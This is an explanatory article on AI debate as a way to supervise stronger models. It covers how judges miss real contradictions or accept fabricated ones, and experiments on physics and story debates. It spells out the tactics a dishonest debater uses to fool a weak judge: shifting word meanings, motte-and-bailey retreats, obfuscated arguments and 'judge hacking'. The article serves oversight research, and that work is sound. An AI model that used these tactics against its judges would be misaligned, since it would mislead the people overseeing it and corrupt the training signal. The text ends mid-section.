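# Missed and Fabricated Contradictions in AI Debate and Critique

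## How a judged debate works and how a judge can misread a contradiction

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system whose answers the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two debaters, often copies of the same language model, defend different answers to a question. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Irving recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that it grew out of Christiano's attempts to break hard questions into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly.

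Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People score or rank answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that on hard questions, raters may be unable to tell true answers from false ones, and the model then learns to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. Debate adds a second, equally capable system that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes.

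### Debate, critique and consultancy

In the 2018 version of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations for either place, because each debater picks the line of argument most likely to settle the question.

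Debaters in this game may choose what to argue for, and may even agree. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that they can count how often the judge picks the right side. The debater with the correct answer is called honest and the other dishonest, whatever either intends.

In critique, one system answers, a critic looks for faults in the answer, and the judge decides whether the faults are real. There is no rival answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. They treated deciding whether a critique points out a legitimate shortcoming as a separate task. This separation makes sense because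 their procedure made the model produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and any fault alleged in a perfect answer is a fabricated objection.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues had their consultants argue for the correct answer half the time. They designed the format as a worst case of training on human feedback, with one unreliable expert facing one rater. With no opponent to point out a contradiction, the judge has to find it alone.

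The verdict matters beyond the single question because developers can use it as a reward in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which two systems debate, a human judges, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour won. The judge's votes can also set the reward directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for example, a solver that won six of eight votes received a reward of 0.75 and its critic received 0.25. After training, the system can answer without a debate, but its behaviour still depends on which arguments won during training. If a judge regularly falls for a trick, training reinforces that trick. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this exploitation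 of a judge's biases "judge hacking".

### Why a refutation needs a judge who recognises it

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". They prove that, with optimal debaters, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and possibly an enormous amount of time.

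Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 100, and Alice claims 26 when there are 25. She must also state how many are below 50 and how many are above. Her two figures have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that range in the same way. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to add and do this one easy check, but the proof assumes that the judge does both without error.

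The 2018 paper also contains a small experiment. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, argued for different readings of it, and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen by the debaters when the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. Without that commitment, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time, so requiring it evidently helped the judge considerably. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, and the judge never had to decide whether an alleged flaw was real.

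In a debate in ordinary language, the judge does have to decide that. Michael and colleagues therefore state the premise conditionally: a debater cannot get away with a claim if the opponent can refute it in a way that convinces the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. An early formal model, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), also allows for debates in which a compelling lie beats the correct answer.

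Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments more by prior belief than by logic, and that a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. They called the adequacy of human judges an empirical question. Under one of their rules, a debater need only show a flaw in *one* of the opponent's arguments to win. This keeps debates short, but it also lets a debater win by persuading the judge of one flaw that does not exist.

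### Real and fabricated contradictions

A debater can contradict itself, for example by giving one date in its opening and another in its reply. To catch this, the judge must remember both statements and see that they concern the same thing. Cross-examination, which questions separate copies of a debater, can expose such conflicts.

A claim can also conflict with its source, as when a debater misreports a figure from a document. The judge's memory is of little help here. Catching the error depends mainly on whether the judge can see the document, and in many experiments only the debaters can see it.

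Finally, the steps of an argument can conflict, when the premises rule out the conclusion or fail to support it. Each sentence may be believable by itself, so the judge has to follow the inference to find the problem. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, with a judge who does not know what most of the words mean.

An invented debate about the safety of a dam shows how a real contradiction differs from a fabricated one. The dishonest debater first says that inspectors visited the dam only once that year, in March. Two turns later he says that they found the crack on their August visit. The honest debater points out that these statements cannot both be true. The dishonest debater then alleges a contradiction in the honest debater's statements that the dam held during the spring flood and that water ran over the top of it. "A dam that held,"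 he objects, "would have kept the water back." But "held" meant only that the dam did not break, and a dam can let water over its crest without breaking. The two statements are compatible, and a judge would see a contradiction only by taking "held" to mean that the dam kept the water back.

If the judge overlooks the conflict between the two inspection dates, or decides that it does not count, the judge has missed a real contradiction. If the judge agrees with the complaint about the flood, the judge has accepted a fabricated one. The *hit rate*, *h*, is the share of real objections that a judge accepts, and the *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of fabricated objections that the judge accepts. The terms come from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains that an observer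 reports a signal whenever the internal impression of one exceeds some criterion. A judge who lowers the criterion catches more real contradictions but also accepts more fabricated ones.

Readers often miss contradictions, even when asked to look for them. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, gave people short stories and asked them to mark each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with what came before. In one story, the characters watch men play cards, but after an unrelated passage the men are described as having played chess. Across three experiments, participants missed at least 40% of the inconsistencies. Readers usually rate consistent sentences correctly. This suggests that an unaided reader has a hit rate of at most 0.6 and a low false-alarm rate. A debater who sets the two conflicting sentences side by side should raise the hit rate, so these figures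 describe a judge in consultancy better than a judge in debate.

However, a judge may still dismiss a contradiction that has been pointed out. *Privacy Washing* (2026) reports a pilot in which a panel of three language models judged pairs of statements from companies' privacy policies that an automatic filter had flagged as contradictory. A human reviewer classed 45 of 71 flagged pairs as genuine contradictions and 19 as borderline, yet the panel dismissed 57 of the 71. The models read a commitment too literally, explained away a practice as consistent with a broad promise, or relied on a distinction between personal and other data that was not in the commitment. In the dam debate, a judge would make the same kind of error by assuming that "only once" meant "only once on schedule". The pilot used one reviewer and an early version of the method, so it gives a poor estimate of how often this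 happens.

### How the two errors combine

A simple model lets us compare the two errors. The honest debater shows the judge one real contradiction in the opponent's case, and the judge accepts it with probability *h*. The dishonest debater alleges one fabricated contradiction, and the judge accepts it with probability *f*. If the judge accepts only one accusation, the debater who made it wins. If the judge accepts both or neither, the judge tosses a coin.

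Suppose that the judge weighs the accusations independently. The judge accepts only the real one with probability *h*(1 − *f*) and then always decides correctly. The judge accepts both with probability *hf* and neither with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*), and in those cases is right half the time. Hence

accuracy = *h*(1 − *f*) + ½[*hf* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)] = ½ + (*h* − *f*)/2.

The judge's accuracy does not depend on whether the two judgments are independent. It equals one half plus half the difference between the chance of accepting only the real accusation and the chance of accepting only the fabricated one. That difference is always *h* − *f*, because the cases in which the judge accepts both cancel out.

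| | *h* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.9, *f* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the real contradiction | 81% | 45% | 45% |
| Accepts only the fabricated one | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Accepts both | 9% | 45% | 5% |
| Accepts neither | 9% | 5% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 70% |

A judge with a hit rate *h* of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.1 is right 90% of the time. Raising the false-alarm rate to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 20 points, and so does lowering the hit rate to 0.5. The credulous judge tosses a coin because both accusations seem sound, and the inattentive judge does so because neither does. A judge who accepts 90% of all accusations, real or fabricated, does no better than chance. Honesty wins more often than it loses only if *h* is greater than *f*, which is the form the premise of Irving and colleagues takes here.

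The formula treats *f* as a fixed property of the judge, but a debater can choose what to fabricate. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured a language model that checks passages for conflicts. The language model wrongly flagged 11.3% of pairs in which one text supported the other, and 30.7% of pairs in which the evidence was inconclusive. Its hit rate was between 79.5% and 86.5%. With a hit rate of 83%, the formula gives an accuracy of 86% against a debater who fabricates conflicts between supporting pairs and 76% against one who uses inconclusive pairs. Training would therefore push the debater towards inconclusive pairs. An honest debater can also lead with the clearest contradiction available, if there is one and the debater finds it. The formula also leaves out replies, repeated accusations and the judge's prior beliefs.

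Missed and fabricated contradictions lower accuracy equally only when the contest is even. In critique, a missed objection lets a wrong answer pass, and a fabricated objection leads the judge to reject a right one. If the critic always objects and a share *p* of the answers is wrong, accuracy is *ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), which matches the debate formula only when *p* is one half. When nine answers in ten are right, the credulous judge in the table drops to 54% and the inattentive one rises to 86%.

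The errors may also differ in their effects on training. *When does debate help a weak judge?* treats accepting wrong answers as the more serious error when verdicts serve as rewards, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. This error can also be the more frequent one. In 14 of the 20 experimental cells in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of a wrong answer. Still, a critic rewarded for fabricated objections will make more of them.

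Averages such as *h* and *f* also don't show whether a judge errs at random. Three independent verdicts from a judge who is right 70% of the time give a correct majority 78% of the time, and more verdicts improve on that. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes this random error, which enough sampling can overcome, from systematic error. If the word "held" misleads the judge on every reading, asking again gives the same wrong verdict.

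## Physics debates in which a debater shifts the meaning of a word

In the dam debate, a word with two meanings made compatible statements look contradictory. In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI saw the opposite trick in real debates between people, where the dishonest debater used a word with two meanings to hide a real contradiction. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these debates and cross-examination, the rule they added to stop the trick.

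Human experts stood in for future AI systems. If a set of rules rewards a physicist for honesty even though the judge knows little physics, developers could train a model under the same rules.

### Why free-text debates failed

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require careful use of concepts but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often got wrong. They gave up on a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could explain why.

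The researchers set a target for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They had first planned a statistical comparison between the accuracy of these judges and that of people who had read a single explanation. They dropped this plan because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and because a high target was quicker to check.

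In the first debates, judges did not reliably find the right answer. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts, usually in a hurry. The team then brought in better judges and let them question the debaters. Even very able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer, so carelessness can't have been the whole problem. In later experiments, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (December 2020), the team admitted only judges who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second requirement excluded people who were good at physics, because they would have been poor stand-ins for a supervisor who cannot check the answer.

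In free text, the dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of the argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question in return. After a few such exchanges, judges lost track of which questions still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion, breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. An honest debater who only attacked these claims did worse than one who also made their own case.

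Barnes and colleagues therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. In each round, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, using at most 250 characters for the position and claims together. Each debater then raises objections to the other's argument, also within 250 characters, and the other concedes or challenges them. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. After several rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a narrow claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

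### How one word can support both halves of a bad argument

This structure committed debaters to particular claims, but not to particular meanings of the words in them. Suppose a debater argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading, X is true but doesn't imply Y, while on another, X would imply Y but is false. If the opponent disputes that X is true, the debater says X had the first meaning all along. If the opponent disputes that X implies Y, the debater uses the second meaning. No single reading makes the whole argument work, but the debater can defend each claim separately. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

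The main example is about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

An example with invented figures shows where the argument fails. If the iceberg weighs 900 kilograms, it floats by displacing 900 litres of water. At first, 700 litres of ice and a 200-litre air bubble are below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 litres of it are under water, because it still has to displace its own weight in water. The ice alone now displaces 200 litres more than before, but the ice and bubble together already displaced 900 litres, so the water level has not changed.

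| What "the iceberg" refers to | Displacement before | Displacement after | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice only | 700 litres | 900 litres | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the trapped air | 900 litres | 900 litres | No | Yes |

The dishonest debater talks about the ice when the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, and about the whole iceberg when the honest debater disputes that water spills over.

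The honest debater can try to explain to the judge that the opponent earlier used the increase to show that water would spill, which requires an increase in the total water displaced, but now defends only an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. To follow this one, the judge has to recall a statement from an earlier round, work out what it must have meant for the conclusion to follow, and compare that with what the opponent is defending now. The dishonest debater's current claim is also true, since the ice does displace more water, so the honest debater can easily seem to be quibbling.

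Asking which meaning the opponent intends doesn't settle the matter, because there are more than two. "The displacement due to the iceberg" can also mean the volume of ice under the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the downward force, which is slightly smaller because air buoys the iceberg up. The debaters cannot rule out every unwanted reading in 250 characters. The judge can't just punish ambiguity, because an honest debater with the same limit will be ambiguous too. Volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas, and Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with harder ones.

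### Cross-examination

The trick works because the dishonest debater knows which half of the argument is under attack before choosing a meaning. Cross-examination removes this knowledge. A debater can ask a question of at most 200 characters about something the opponent wrote earlier. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after writing that passage and with no knowledge of what happened later, answers in at most 200 characters. The questioner can then show the judge the exchange in place of an ordinary argument. These exchanges take place outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on those that a debater quotes.

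In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. If the copies usually answer "ice only", the honest debater quotes this and attacks the conclusion, because more displacement by the ice need not raise the water. If they usually answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the description of what happens, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. If the answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge two conflicting answers.

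The copies may also refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question to address any objection to it, and quoting the refusal if that fails. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on that claim later. Barnes and colleagues concede that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

The judge's task becomes much easier, because the judge can read a definition in the opponent's own words instead of reconstructing what a word must have meant two rounds ago. Barnes and colleagues also tell judges that exactly one debater is trying to be truthful and helpful, and that a debater caught lying or misleading should lose. Under these instructions, a single clear inconsistency can decide a debate.

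A dispute about prime numbers illustrates the rules. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. In the next round, the dishonest debater claims that five of them are up to 10, and the honest debater says four. The dishonest debater gets five by adding three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10". There are two only if "between" includes 5, and then the total counts 5 twice. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater to define the range with inequality signs. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so the honest debater disputes the count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition.

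#### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination extends the problems debate can in theory solve from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. In the PSPACE problems covered by the 2018 proof, a debater can write out everything in the computer's memory for the judge at any point in the calculation. If the memory is too large to write out, the debaters can only describe it vaguely, and the meaning of a vague description can shift, as the meaning of "the iceberg" did.

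NEXP consists of the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check step by step, even if the proof is exponentially long. Cross-examination makes it unnecessary to write down a proof that would be too long to write. The honest debater asks copies of the opponent, all restored to the start of the debate, about single entries in the proof, such as one digit in memory at step one million. The copies don't know which part of the proof is in dispute, so they can't adjust their answers to fit. Together, their answers work like a complete written proof. If the conclusion is false, some step in this proof must break the rules, and the honest debater finds it by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. The judge reads only the few digits involved in that step. If the copies have no settled answer about one of those digits, the honest debater repeats the question until two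 answers conflict.

This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who know everything their opponents know, including how the copies will answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove a more modest result for debaters with limited computing power. One debater writes out a whole calculation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They also explain that a language model can be copied by running it several times, or by asking it the question with the earlier debate messages removed from its input. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with language models.

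#### Versions for human players

People cannot be copied, so the OpenAI team had to approximate the rule. In one version, a debater who receives an unexpected answer may take the debate back to the relevant round, where the opponent commits to an answer and the two replay the debate from that point. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. If a debate runs to the end without interruption, both sides must have been able to predict the answers that mattered to them.

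The other version uses teams of two. A debater who suspects that an opponent has adapted an answer to the course of the debate can challenge it. The opponent's partner, who sees only the debate up to the disputed statement, then answers the same question. The challenger's partner reads both answers and guesses which came from the person who had not seen the rest. A correct guess wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it, and a reader soon pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of persuading the judge should challenge at once.

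The evidence that cross-examination works is limited. The team wrote that it seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they reported no success rate.

### When an honest debater slips

The rules let a debater ask the copies a question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show. This helps against an opponent who equivocates. If the copies give each of two meanings half the time, ten answers will include both meanings 99.8% of the time.

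But the dishonest debater may do the same to the honest one. Suppose an honest debater gives a wrong or careless answer 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance of at least one slip in ten answers is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The dishonest debater will therefore have a slip to quote in two debates out of five, or in about one in ten if the slip rate is only 1%. The slip does conflict with the honest debater's other answers, but the objection is fabricated when the dishonest debater presents the slip as a fault in the argument, which never depended on it. A judge who follows the instruction to punish misleading statements might well accept the objection.

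The judge could ask to see all ten answers and count an inconsistency only when each of two conflicting answers appeared at least three times. The judge would still catch an equivocator who uses each meaning half the time in 89% of cases, and would wrongly flag the honest debater in about 1%. But a cleverer equivocator would then use one meaning less often to avoid detection. The calculation also assumes that slips are independent, which is optimistic, because a language model that misunderstands a question may misunderstand it in most of its answers. A tally would make this misunderstanding look like a considered position.

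A dishonest debater can look for questions that two copies of an honest debater would answer differently. One reader who commented on the post by Barnes and colleagues worried that questions could be abstruse and irrelevant enough to the debate to make this likely. Another asked whether honest debaters might also use a term in two senses, such as using *x* for 2 in one place and, after squaring it, for 4 in another. This reader expected the context to make the difference clear. But in cross-examination the judge sees short quotations without much of their context, so two correct uses of a word can look like a contradiction.

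Training is also a problem, because a debater does better when its opponent can't predict its answers but all its own copies give the same answer. Barnes and colleagues compare this to teams playing rock-paper-scissors, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They suspected that this game has no stable solution and that models trained on it might behave strangely.

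### Flaws that nobody can locate

Cross-examination helps a debater only if they know which statement to question. Barnes ran into this problem when she played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was confident that they do if there is no friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. On the dishonest side, she argued that one pipe has higher pressure and squirts farther, using Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. When she played the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

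In what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem, the dishonest debater makes a long argument with a few bad steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, but neither knows where it is. Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048, an enormous number used as a challenge in cryptography, has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows it does, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number *N* and claims that there are no factors below *N* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors, which is thought to take an impractical amount of computation.

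A dishonest debater can do the same with almost any false claim. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks an unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way, using a new statement. After two rounds there are four assertions, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024, so an opponent who challenges one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake.

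The dishonest debater looks for relevant claims that an honest person might make and that are about as likely to be true as false if the overall answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments from such claims for all the physics questions they were studying.

Correct arguments can be long and fragile, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments will distrust some correct ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of the physics questions, they had around 30 claims before they were halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest debater can object that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest debater can make the same objection to an obfuscated argument. The judge has no way to tell which objection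 is real. Accepting every objection of this kind defeats sound arguments, and rejecting every one lets obfuscated arguments through. In both cases the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the judge does no better than chance.

One reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's contradictions and unsupported steps. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Debate was supposed to let a judge trust far longer arguments after seeing only small parts of them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this hope had been too optimistic for debaters with limited computing power. A judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters would have the resources to verify in full.

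### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One system, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim on which the estimator seems wrong, and the next round is about that subclaim.

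Before each new set of probabilities, the prover says whether the estimator's last figure for the claim was too high, too low or about right. If the new figures imply a higher probability for the claim, a prover who said "too low" adds the difference to its score, and one who said "too high" loses that amount. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the new figures. Later rounds count for more, so a late success can make up for earlier losses.

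In an obfuscated argument, for example, the prover might divide a false claim into ten subclaims of ten steps each, where one of the hundred steps is wrong and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0, each subclaim 90%, and each step of the chosen subclaim 99%. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. In the last round, the prover can bet that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is correct and loses 0.99 in the other case. Its average gain is therefore zero, and the estimator wins without finding the mistake.

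But the estimator can give the same figures when all hundred steps are correct. The prover then gains only 0.01 in the last round, although the estimator was completely wrong about the claim. The method therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If the probability of misjudging each subclaim is at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. A conclusion that needs all of its ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. Their example of a more stable conclusion is that most studies of a drug show it to be effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

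The proof guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument a minimum average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. A prover who always answers wrongly earns at most a small amount, which the estimator can reduce further by computing more. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, the honest prover's minimum is only 1/4,096, and training would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims it contains a factor of about a billion, so the prover has to divide each claim into only a few parts.

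The guarantee for honest provers also requires that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, and the scheme treats the final human judgment as the truth. In a discussion of the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving added that the estimator has to know roughly what the prover knows, because a much stronger prover could hide things. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the theorem. The revised version dates from July 2026.

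The method requires stability only to protect honest provers. If the prover's argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it whether or not it is correct. The method therefore avoids accepting obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects sound ones that depend on every step, such as most mathematical proofs. This may not matter much for mathematics, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check. The physics arguments are a harder case. Barnes objected in the same discussion that the new method does not solve the examples from 2020, where it was hard to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones. She allowed that the honest debaters of that time might have found sturdier arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

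One attempt to train models in this way did not get far enough to find out. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long passages, and larger models to check the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from them. But they used shallow debates and weak models, and the failure of a prover that cannot divide up a claim sensibly is little evidence about the incentives. They do not regard their results as a refutation, and they did not test obfuscated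 arguments directly.

Irving thought that most debate experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes asked for studies with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted a standard like the one she had used in 2019, which was whether judges reach the correct answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin.

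## Debates about stories the judge has not read

Judges in the physics debates had no text in which to look up a disputed claim. Researchers at New York University added one in two projects, from 2022 and 2023. People argued about the plots of science fiction stories and could quote the story to a judge who had little or no time to read it. In 2022, written arguments did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser, though some overlooked obvious conflicts or turned against an honest debater over a minor false statement.

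Both projects used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them stories of about 5,000 words. The plots are invented, so judges can rarely answer from general knowledge. Each project kept two options per question, the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

### Arguments from hired writers

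In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if the answer was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges, 194 Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds with the story. In some tasks they saw only the story, in others they also saw the quotations for both answers, and in others the arguments as well.

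About half the questions had a wrong option that tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations. With both quotations and arguments, they were right 71.7% of the time, so the arguments did not improve on the quotations alone.

Of 91 workers who later described their approach, 51 had used the arguments and 21 had decided to ignore them, some after finding them too misleading. Workers' accuracy did not differ significantly with the approach they reported. A judge who ignores all arguments accepts neither fabricated objections nor real ones. If ignoring them does not lower accuracy, the arguments probably misled judges about as often as they informed them.

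Neither writer had responded to the other, so neither could point out a contradiction in the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They selected 16 judges, the more accurate half of a pilot group, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges moved a slider towards one answer or left it in the middle to abstain. Under a simple payment scheme, judges would earn more on average by abstaining when they were less than 60% sure. A stricter scheme raised this threshold to 75%.

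| Payment scheme | What judges saw with the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple | Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strict | Quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strict | Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who had read only the first round of arguments were right 72.8% of the time, so the counter-arguments did not help either. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Compared with judges without arguments, those who read arguments under the simple scheme were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Those who read arguments under the strict scheme were slightly less likely to be confidently wrong.

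When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments, every type averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were attacking, so poor writing doesn't explain the result. The writers who defended wrong answers took facts out of context or lied. Many judges said they looked for "logical inconsistencies" or relied on the quotations, more to rule an answer out than to rule one in. This only works if the judge can tell a real inconsistency from an alleged one.

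#### An honest argument called deceptive

Parrish and colleagues picked one question at random as an example. It asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has carried off a group of people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The incorrect answer differs only in replacing the masters with bounty hunters.

The honest writer quotes the ship pleading with a passenger not to hurt himself, because its masters will be displeased, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest writer quotes the same plea and argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. In the second round, the dishonest writer calls the honest argument "deceptive" for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and cites as evidence a phrase comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare.

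The honest writer did leave out the trap. But a ship can trap people and still care most about delivering them unharmed, so the trap does not conflict with the honest answer. It doesn't support the other answer either, because scientists could set a trap just as bounty hunters could. The objection is fabricated, although it uses a genuine quotation. It also shifts the judge's attention from who the masters are to the writer's character.

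The honest side's rebuttal contains a much better objection. It quotes the ship telling the passengers that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" them, which is hard to reconcile with bounty hunters. Both sides' objections include a quotation from the story, so the judge has to notice that only one bears on the difference between the answers.

### Debates that the judge can prolong

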